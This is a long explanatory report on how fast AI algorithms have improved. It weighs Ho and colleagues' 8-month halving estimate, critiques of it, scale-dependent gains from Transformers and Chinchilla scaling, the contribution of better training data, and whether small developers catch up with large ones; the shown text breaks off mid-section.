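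Constant factors are rarely such a problem. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps for 65% of their algorithm families, and found almost no tendency for constant factors to grow as algorithms improved. They named fast matrix multiplication as an important exception, and knew of no working implementation of the record-setting methods from 1990 onward. Strassen's much simpler method is still useful on modern GPUs.

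The November proof also shows that an exact method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions at every size, even if additions aren't counted. For the 4,096-row matrices in the software example, that is 67 million, so no exact algorithm can reduce the standard method's count by more than a factor of 1,024. Rewriting the program in that example made it 53,000 times faster without removing any multiplications. The ETH Zurich researchers replaced each multiplication with dozens and still finished sooner, because they used circuits that do those multiplications quickly.

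## How fast did language-model algorithms appear to improve?

Two language models rarely perform equally well, so researchers can't compare them just by counting steps, as they can with two methods of multiplying matrices that reach the same answer. They also have to work out how much of the difference in performance comes from better methods and how much from extra compute. Ho and colleagues attempted this for models published over more than a decade. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Later work tries to explain or disputes their estimated total gain of about 22,000-fold.

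### From falling loss to effective compute

The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. They measured performance by the loss on three standard texts: two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. They kept the 231 models for which they also knew the publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They then removed about 50 of these by limiting each paper to three models, so that one team's near-identical models would not count as separate evidence.

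They started from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. N_eff and D_eff are the "effective" model size and data, meaning the amounts that a developer would have needed at the reference date to get the same result. Putting them into the scaling law gives:

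L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α × g_N × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β × g_D × t)

The regression estimates the exponent β from differences between models with more and less data, and the time trend β × g_D from differences between earlier and later models. Dividing the trend by the exponent gives g_D, so the estimate of g_D depends heavily on β. For example, if the part of the loss due to limited data falls by 4% a year while the amount of data stays the same, getting the same reduction from extra data would take about 2.8 times as much data with a β of 0.04, but only 12% more with a β of 0.37.

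Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. A combined rate of 1.04 per year gives a halving time of 8 months.

The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each one predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those models' performance. Versions in which the exponents changed over time did almost as well, at 88% to 91%. The data therefore cannot show whether better methods reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

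"Algorithmic" is also a loose label for the result, because cleaner training text lowers the loss just as a better design does, and the regression cannot separate the two effects.

### Where the 22,000 comes from

The often-quoted 8 months is a rounded figure. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, the preferred formula gave 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the final version, for the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, it gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The median across different formulas was 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. (The abstract calls this a 90% interval and the main text a 95% one.)

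The 22,000-fold gain in efficiency covers 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. The calculation uses the halving time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues give the window as 2012 to 2023, which would lower the yearly gain from 3.0-fold to 2.5-fold. At 2.83-fold a year, methods would reach the same total in 9.6 years, less than the 11 years in that window.

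Over nine years, compounding also turns moderate uncertainty about the rate into enormous uncertainty about the total gain. The gain would be 28-fold with a halving time of 22.5 months and more than 10¹⁹-fold with one of 1.7 months, though Ho and colleagues are themselves skeptical of rates that fast. They never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between actual models, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation from the estimated rate rather than a measured saving.

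Training compute grew even more than efficiency did. The paper's text reports growth of about a million-fold since 2014, while one of its charts shows 17 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods accounted for 42% of the growth in effective compute if the first figure is right and 38% if the second is.

A different calculation gives methods a smaller share. The researchers took pairs of models and estimated how much of the improvement came from more parameters, more data and better methods, averaging over the different orders in which these could be added. Methods accounted for roughly 5% to 40%. Their share was 44% between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one word at a time) and a 2016 LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. It was 7% between an early Transformer and GPT-3. Methods kept improving, but developers were increasing compute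 so fast that the same rate of improvement in methods made up less of the total.

The Transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 in this analysis, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. When the researchers removed all Transformers from the data, too few models remained to show whether other methods had improved.

### Separating time from compute

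Any such regression is weak at separating better methods from greater scale, because newer models were also larger and trained on more text. Suppose every developer quadrupled its compute each year, and removable loss fell by 10% a year. Different scaling exponents would fit these data perfectly but imply different rates of progress. If the exponent is 0.076, the extra compute explains the whole decline and methods did not improve. If it is 0.05, methods became about twice as efficient each year, and if it is 0.03, more than eight times as efficient.

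The real data are less extreme, because some developers trained small models in later years. But they include few models from before 2017, and the researchers acknowledge that the correlation makes the two causes hard to separate.

More data of the same kind would help with that problem, but not with the one raised in Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but some are ahead, and the size of their lead may affect how much data and compute they choose to use.

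The bias could make estimated progress too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression counts some of the effect of their skill as an effect of data, so it overestimates the exponent and underestimates progress. But developers with better methods might stop at modest datasets because they are already ahead, which would reverse both errors. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. When the true growth rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% if skill and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5.

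Whitfill suspects that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed find a data exponent of about 0.37, whereas the regression found about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent nine times too small would overstate the growth rate ninefold. He calls this "very much a first-pass argument," since the two studies differ in many other ways.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as "about an order of magnitude." It divides the exponential growth rate by nine, which would turn a yearly gain of 2.8-fold into 12% and a halving time of 8 months into six years. The total gain since 2014 would fall from 22,000-fold to threefold, not to roughly 2,000-fold, as readers could easily assume.

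A correction that large is hard to believe. In one direct comparison, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation model while using 61 times less compute. Whitfill's equations also suggest that selection can't explain most of the gap between the exponents. If selection had shrunk the exponent ninefold, the regression would also have attributed most of the benefit of growing datasets to the passage of time. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, the regression would have shown data efficiency rising more than a thousandfold a year even if methods had not improved at all, but it showed only a three- or fourfold gain for data and parameters together.

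A more likely reason for much of the gap is that most versions of the formula left out E, the loss that no model can remove. Without E, the exponent describes the percentage fall in the whole loss, which is smaller than the percentage fall in the removable part. But leaving out E shrinks the time trend in the same way, so the ratio between the exponent and the time trend changes little. Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to the halving time.

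This weakens the case for a ninefold correction, but not Whitfill's general point that no regression on developers' own choices can rule out a bias in either direction. He recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or data from cases where something changed developers' compute without affecting their methods.

Anson Ho, the original study's first author, replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He called the note "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that growth might be up to nine times slower. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code. Fixing it barely changed the numbers, but with updated data the 95% interval now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes 2- to 6-fold from "a 2024 study." That range is far too narrow and matches the interval in the first version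 of Ho's paper.

### What other researchers hold fixed

Several newer estimates cover later models or use different measures of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also used a combined score in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of FutureTech compared 809 models on a single exam. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach studied a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible.

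| Source | Yearly gain | Models or period | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2019–2026 | Loss, model size and dataset |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts |
| Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson | about 3.5-fold | 2022–2025, no reasoning models | Exam score and developer |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | Leading models, including reasoning models | Combined capability score |
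| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2023–2025 | Combined capability score |

The estimates rise as the researchers hold less fixed. The lowest comes from the competition, in which all entrants use the same dataset, the same eight chips and a model of about 124 million parameters, and must reach a loss of 3.28. They can't improve by changing scale, which avoids the problem Whitfill described. Entrants have cut the computing required about 30-fold. The competition began only in 2024, but its starting point copies the 2019 model GPT-2, so Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the rate to 2.2-fold a year. However, competitors can tune their methods to one small target, and some of their tricks probably won't work on larger models.

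The exam study gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, which accounts for lasting differences between companies but not for decisions about individual models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between a period centered on April 2023 and one centered on November 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. On a mathematics test the gain was 11-fold.

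The full 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and no further gain came after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain over the whole period was only 2.2-fold, and the data are consistent with no gain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues addressed the identification problem most directly, by estimating the effect of compute separately rather than in the same regression as the effect of time. They first measured how capability rises with compute within families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. They then used that slope to calculate how much of the progress at the frontier the extra compute could explain, and counted the rest as better methods.

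This is a good design, but the researchers had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The slope for the whole analysis therefore depends on twelve models. The estimated rate of progress is 5-fold a year from the first Llama family, 4-fold from Llama 2 and 20-fold from Llama 3.1. The researchers don't know why the last estimate is so different, and their overall range is 1- to 50-fold.

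MIRI's method is simpler. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Each line rests on few models, so release dates can strongly affect its slope. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

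The higher estimates also measure more than better training methods. MIRI includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, and the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. MIRI's figure is thus more informative about how little compute a developer needs to catch up with an existing model than about how little is needed to train a model that is better than any other. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out distilled models because the uncounted compute could distort the relationship between a model's capability and the compute used in its final training run.

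Some estimates agree more closely, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 8-month halving time beside a guess of 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3-fold a year from falling prices for using models. Prices reflect the cost of running a trained model, which can fall for different reasons than the cost of training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines that price-based estimate with three based on training to get 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

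The most reasonable estimate for pre-training alone seems to be a gain of about 2- to 4-fold a year. In support of this, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test, and Epoch AI estimates that this difference implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Ho's best guess with post-training included is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

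Ho finds even his own guess hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods that save more compute as models grow.

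## Do better algorithms save more when more computing is used?

The 22,000-fold estimate assumes that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in training runs of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training old and new designs side by side. Most of the changes they tried saved little. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data seem to save more as training runs get larger. These two changes account for most of the progress the researchers could find, although the researchers had to project the size of the gain far beyond their experiments.

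Gundlach and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026, roughly halving their estimate of total progress from 2012 to 2023, from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Some other sources use the older figures. A forum summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, credits the two changes with 91% of the gains, a share that comes from the first version's calculation for 2025 levels of compute. Tadepalli used the 6,930-fold estimate in October 2026.

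### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If an older method needs C FLOPs to reach some loss, the newer one needs C/f(C) FLOPs to reach the same loss.

Whether the gain changes with scale depends on the scaling exponents. If the removable loss is A_old × C^(−α_old) for the older method and A_new × C^(−α_new) for the newer one, setting the two equal gives:

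f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the exponents are equal, the last power is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the newer method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as developers add compute.

### Small savings that don't multiply

The researchers first ran ablations, in which they replaced single components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older or alternative ones. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

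| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark word positions | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | less than 1.05 |

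The savings also overlapped. When the researchers undid four of the post-2017 changes at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was only 1.33. For all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't fit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Any study that tests changes one at a time and multiplies the results could make the same mistake.

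Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which pay off mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, but only about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalization (a form of the rescaling). They then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes:

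| Change | Their category | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to do the same arithmetic | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods simplify attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate words to one another. A gain below 1 means the change wasted compute.

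These results only weakly support the two categories. The supposedly independent gains shrank as the model grew, and the combination lost about half its value. The dependent methods only went from harmful to roughly neutral, and their figures may contain an error, because in the larger model both reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. We also can't infer much about models a thousand times larger from two sizes this close together.

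### LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues varied the size more widely. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range, all on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

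LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Halving the removable loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM, compared with the Transformer's 1,700 times. To find out how much the Transformer saves, we can calculate its loss at some level of compute and solve the second equation for the compute at which an LSTM would match it:

| Transformer's compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Compute an LSTM needs (FLOPs) | Ratio |
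|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.70 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.37 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 2.66 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. An LSTM would need roughly a tenth of Grok 4's training compute to match a typical notable model from 2023.

When the exponents differ, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs depends on which model is trained with that much compute. In the table, it is the Transformer. The formal definition of f(C) fixes the older method's compute instead, and a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs using about 365 times less compute. This figure and the table's come from the same two curves.

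Other changes hardly affected the exponent. The researchers built a "Retro Transformer" without four of the post-2017 improvements, and its exponent was 0.089. If the small difference from the modern design's exponent is real, the modern design's advantage over the Retro Transformer would nearly double between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, while its advantage over LSTMs increases 240-fold. The choice of rule for adjusting the parameters also made little difference to the exponent. Similarly, Gundlach found that the winning tricks in the competition to train small models quickly helped about as much at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million, or slightly less.

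### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. With ten times the compute, the developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with larger models and a more careful setup, and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They trained Chinchilla to demonstrate this. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), it had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion, with the same compute and four times as much data.

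Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from Hoffmann's scaling law, which they assumed was true, rather than measuring it. They worked out the loss a developer would reach by following Kaplan's rule, then the least compute that could reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and training text. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's rule leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The best split of the same compute would be about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Using the best split, a developer could match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

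According to their formula, switching rules saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOPs but cuts the compute needed about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOPs. This could explain why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of expensive runs.

### Adding up the gains

For a 2023 budget, the researchers put the gains together like this:

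| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The last factor combines a total gain of about 1.3 from the small improvements in the ablations with a gain of about 2 from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The researchers took the second figure from published comparisons because mixture-of-experts is hard to test in small models.

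The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year for 11 years. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times larger than this total.

That gap makes the result more believable. The first version left only a factor of 3.2 unexplained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that this was too little, because the study had left out methods for handling long texts, which must have contributed something. The revised total leaves more room for these methods and for better data. But the 22,000 figure is so uncertain that getting close to it is not a strong test of the result.

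### Progress compared with what?

Measured algorithmic progress can depend on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a case in which developers keep training the same design, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts, with ever more compute. Its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, so someone comparing it only with LSTMs might conclude that researchers kept finding better methods. But the design is always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, so progress measured against dense Transformers is zero.

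The gain came from the invention of the Transformer and the compute together. An LSTM with the same budget would have done far worse, but there is no unique way to divide the gain between the two. The important question is what would have happened to measured progress if budgets had stopped growing.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to compare efficiency gains with rising and fixed compute. With compute rising along its historical path, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, so the compute needed halved about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the gain was only 155-fold (about 160-fold in the revised curves) and the halving time was 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so later progress at that scale was slower still. Counting only the changes whose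 gains don't depend on scale, Tadepalli calculates efficiency growth of about 9% a year.

Scale dependence also makes it less reliable to count better algorithms as extra "effective" compute, as is commonly done. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this simplification but warns that better algorithms and more compute may affect capabilities differently if the gains from algorithms depend on scale.

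The estimate of zero progress relative to dense Transformers is uncertain because it assumes that mixture-of-experts always doubles efficiency. Forethought, a research organization, points to two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. If the gain in 2023 were 7-fold, the total would rise to about 11,800-fold, within a factor of 2 of the 22,000-fold estimate, and progress relative to dense Transformers would no longer be zero. The MIT FutureTech researchers acknowledge that the gain from newer mixture-of-experts recipes might depend on scale, but say that these recipes fall outside the period they studied.

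### Five orders of magnitude

The study's biggest weakness is how far it extrapolates from its experiments. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the 2023 budget is 130,000 times larger. Finding the point where an LSTM matches a 2023 Transformer requires extending the LSTM's curve even further, to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM the researchers trained.

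They tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger:

| What stays fixed | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 485 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient in the fitted curve | 17 | 2.16 million |

The first row is the fairer test, because fixing the coefficient means fixing the loss at a single FLOP, and a new exponent then changes the predicted loss even at sizes where the researchers measured it. But even the first row's range is wide. A small change, such as an LSTM exponent of 0.061 or 0.074 instead of 0.067, is enough to produce yearly gains ranging from 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all of these cases, so that conclusion is much safer than the figure of 3,360.

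The statistical fits are very tight, with margins of at most 0.001 on the exponents, but a curve can fit well over the measured range and still bend later. Later researchers blamed the error in Kaplan's rule partly on the small size of Kaplan's models. The paper corrects for that error, but it also extrapolates from small models.

The experiments could overstate or understate Transformers' advantage over LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, so a better recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make use of long contexts, so short passages may hide part of their advantage.

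Independent evidence supports the general idea. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that adding layers to a Transformer during training raises its scaling exponent. The saving grew from 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10²¹. They also trained a model with eight times more compute than any they had used to fit the curve, and its loss matched their prediction. This tested the extrapolation directly, though over less than one order of magnitude of compute.

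Chen and colleagues project that the saving will reach only 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. Over the same five orders of magnitude, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would grow about 86-fold. They also note that most innovations change the constant in a scaling law but not the exponent, which fits the FutureTech ablations. Large changes in the exponent therefore seem to be rare, and the accuracy of a forecast based on the last decade depends heavily on whether another occurs.

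Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the results lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale dependence, but he objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude." He also pointed out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data could explain this more easily than scale dependence could.

### How much of the progress is really better data?

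Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not measure gains from better data. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, but he conceded that without detailed evidence his case was "theoretically just vibes."

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a representative public recipe for building a model and a representative public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections begin with web pages that Reddit users had linked to and end with UltraFineWeb, a web scrape filtered by a program trained to pick out useful text. Patel and Han trained models from scratch with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored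 them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Better text was worth 12.0 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes.

Patel and Han's result challenges the FutureTech study less than it first appears to, because they start in 2019, after the switch to Transformers, and so leave out the largest change in the FutureTech study. The results for later changes to models are similar. Patel and Han find a gain of 3.7, compared with 2.6 in the FutureTech study when its two scale-dependent changes are excluded.

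The paper calls the two improvements "mostly independent" because adding separate effects of text and recipe explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the gains overlap more than this suggests. Effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute savings. Multiplying the 12.0-fold gain from text by the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe gives 44-fold, while the reported joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. The new recipe therefore adds only about 25% if the text is upgraded first, and better text gives about a 4-fold gain instead of 12-fold if the recipe is upgraded first. On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for between about half and about nine-tenths of the joint gain, depending on the order. "Mostly data" is still a fair summary at this scale, but the threefold advantage of text over the recipe is uncertain.

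The results also depend on the choice of tests. Filters that favor educational text will help a model more at answering multiple-choice questions than at predicting ordinary prose. Patel and Han acknowledge that tests of coding or problem solving might have given very different results. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based collection, probably because little of that material is useful for English multiple-choice questions.

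Since the 22,000-fold estimate measures loss on standard texts, a gain in test scores can't simply account for the remaining factor of 6.5, though better data could still explain part of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while the makers of the best one reported a 10-fold gain. Gundlach guesses that better text of the same quantity gave a gain of about 2- to 4-fold between GPT-2 and its recent replications. He thinks the way developers used their data mattered more, because GPT-2's developers trained it on the same small collection many times.

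Savings from better data may also shrink as compute grows, whereas savings from Transformers grew. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn something even from bad pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best filter keeps more text as compute rises. For one collection, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best in the smaller runs, but the predicted best at 10²³ FLOPs is the top 10%. For another collection, it is the top 30%.

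Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered with unfiltered text. They used a sample of 670 million tokens from the web and five filters that each kept between 2% and 50% of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute, models of at least 330 million parameters did best on it. Large models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared close together.

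These models were trained on many passes over the same small sample, so the result applies when a developer has a lot of compute relative to its text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is around 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so filters should remain useful for some time. But a 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOPs is probably a poor guide to how much the largest developers would gain from better text.

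## Do falling costs let small AI developers catch up with large ones?

Small developers benefit from cheaper chips and published methods without paying for the research behind them. FutureTech's researchers have argued both that this will bring small developers close to the leaders and that the largest developers gain the most from better methods. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that smaller developers reach a given level of performance within months of the leaders and for much less money, but by then the leaders have improved further.

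### Two developers on one curve

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make the optimistic case. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both follow the same scaling law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute, which starts at 10²⁰ FLOPs for both. Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply the value of each FLOP by 2.8, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the large developer's 14-fold. These numbers give the following results:

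| Year | Large developer's spending | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap | Ratio of removable losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 | 52 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the large developer has little loss left to remove. By year 20 it would have to spend roughly the world's annual economic output to stay 0.01 ahead. It would stop long before that, so the gap would close sooner.

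The timing depends on the scaling exponent. With the exponent of 0.093 the group later measured for Transformers, the same formula gives a peak at 5.6 years. The argument also assumes that both developers get every improvement in chips and methods, and that their models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. The researchers are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated text, because these models can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain.

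Even if all the assumptions hold, the small developer catches up in only one sense. The ratio of its removable loss to the large developer's rises from 1.8 in year 3 to 52 in year 20. The small developer's delay also grows by almost half a year every year, and in year 10 it reaches the loss that the large developer had after 5.2 years.

### When a small gap in loss matters

An ideal observer could detect a gap of 0.01 between two models from less than a page of text. The paper calculates that, to tell which model predicts text better with a 5% chance of error, the observer would need about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap. That is 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 in year 20.

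*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows when the argument extends to other measures of performance. The gap always disappears eventually if the measure has a ceiling, as an exam score does. Without a ceiling, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. Hardly anything grows that slowly. Raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPs adds only 0.69 to log(log C).

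One ability can have both kinds of measure. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on a share ε of steps will finish half of all tasks that are about 0.69/ε steps long:

| | Small developer | Large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per step, early | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Task length, early | 69 steps | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| Mistakes per step, later | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08 points |
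| Task length, later | 693 steps | 3,466 steps | 2,773 steps |

The models' error rates converge even as the gap between the lengths of task they can complete grows. A small gap in loss can therefore mean a large gap in useful ability. Which measure matters depends on the user. A programmer who checks the code every few hours cares about the error rate and will eventually be happy with the cheaper model, but one who wants to hand over a month of work cares about task length. In a contest with a single winner, such as a bid for a contract, even a tiny lead can be very valuable.

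### Do small developers get the better methods?

The two-developer example assumes that methods spread freely. Mertens and colleagues tested something close to this in their study of 809 language models, which separates the effect of compute from those of shared progress and of each developer's own methods (its "secret sauce"). Their regression is:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

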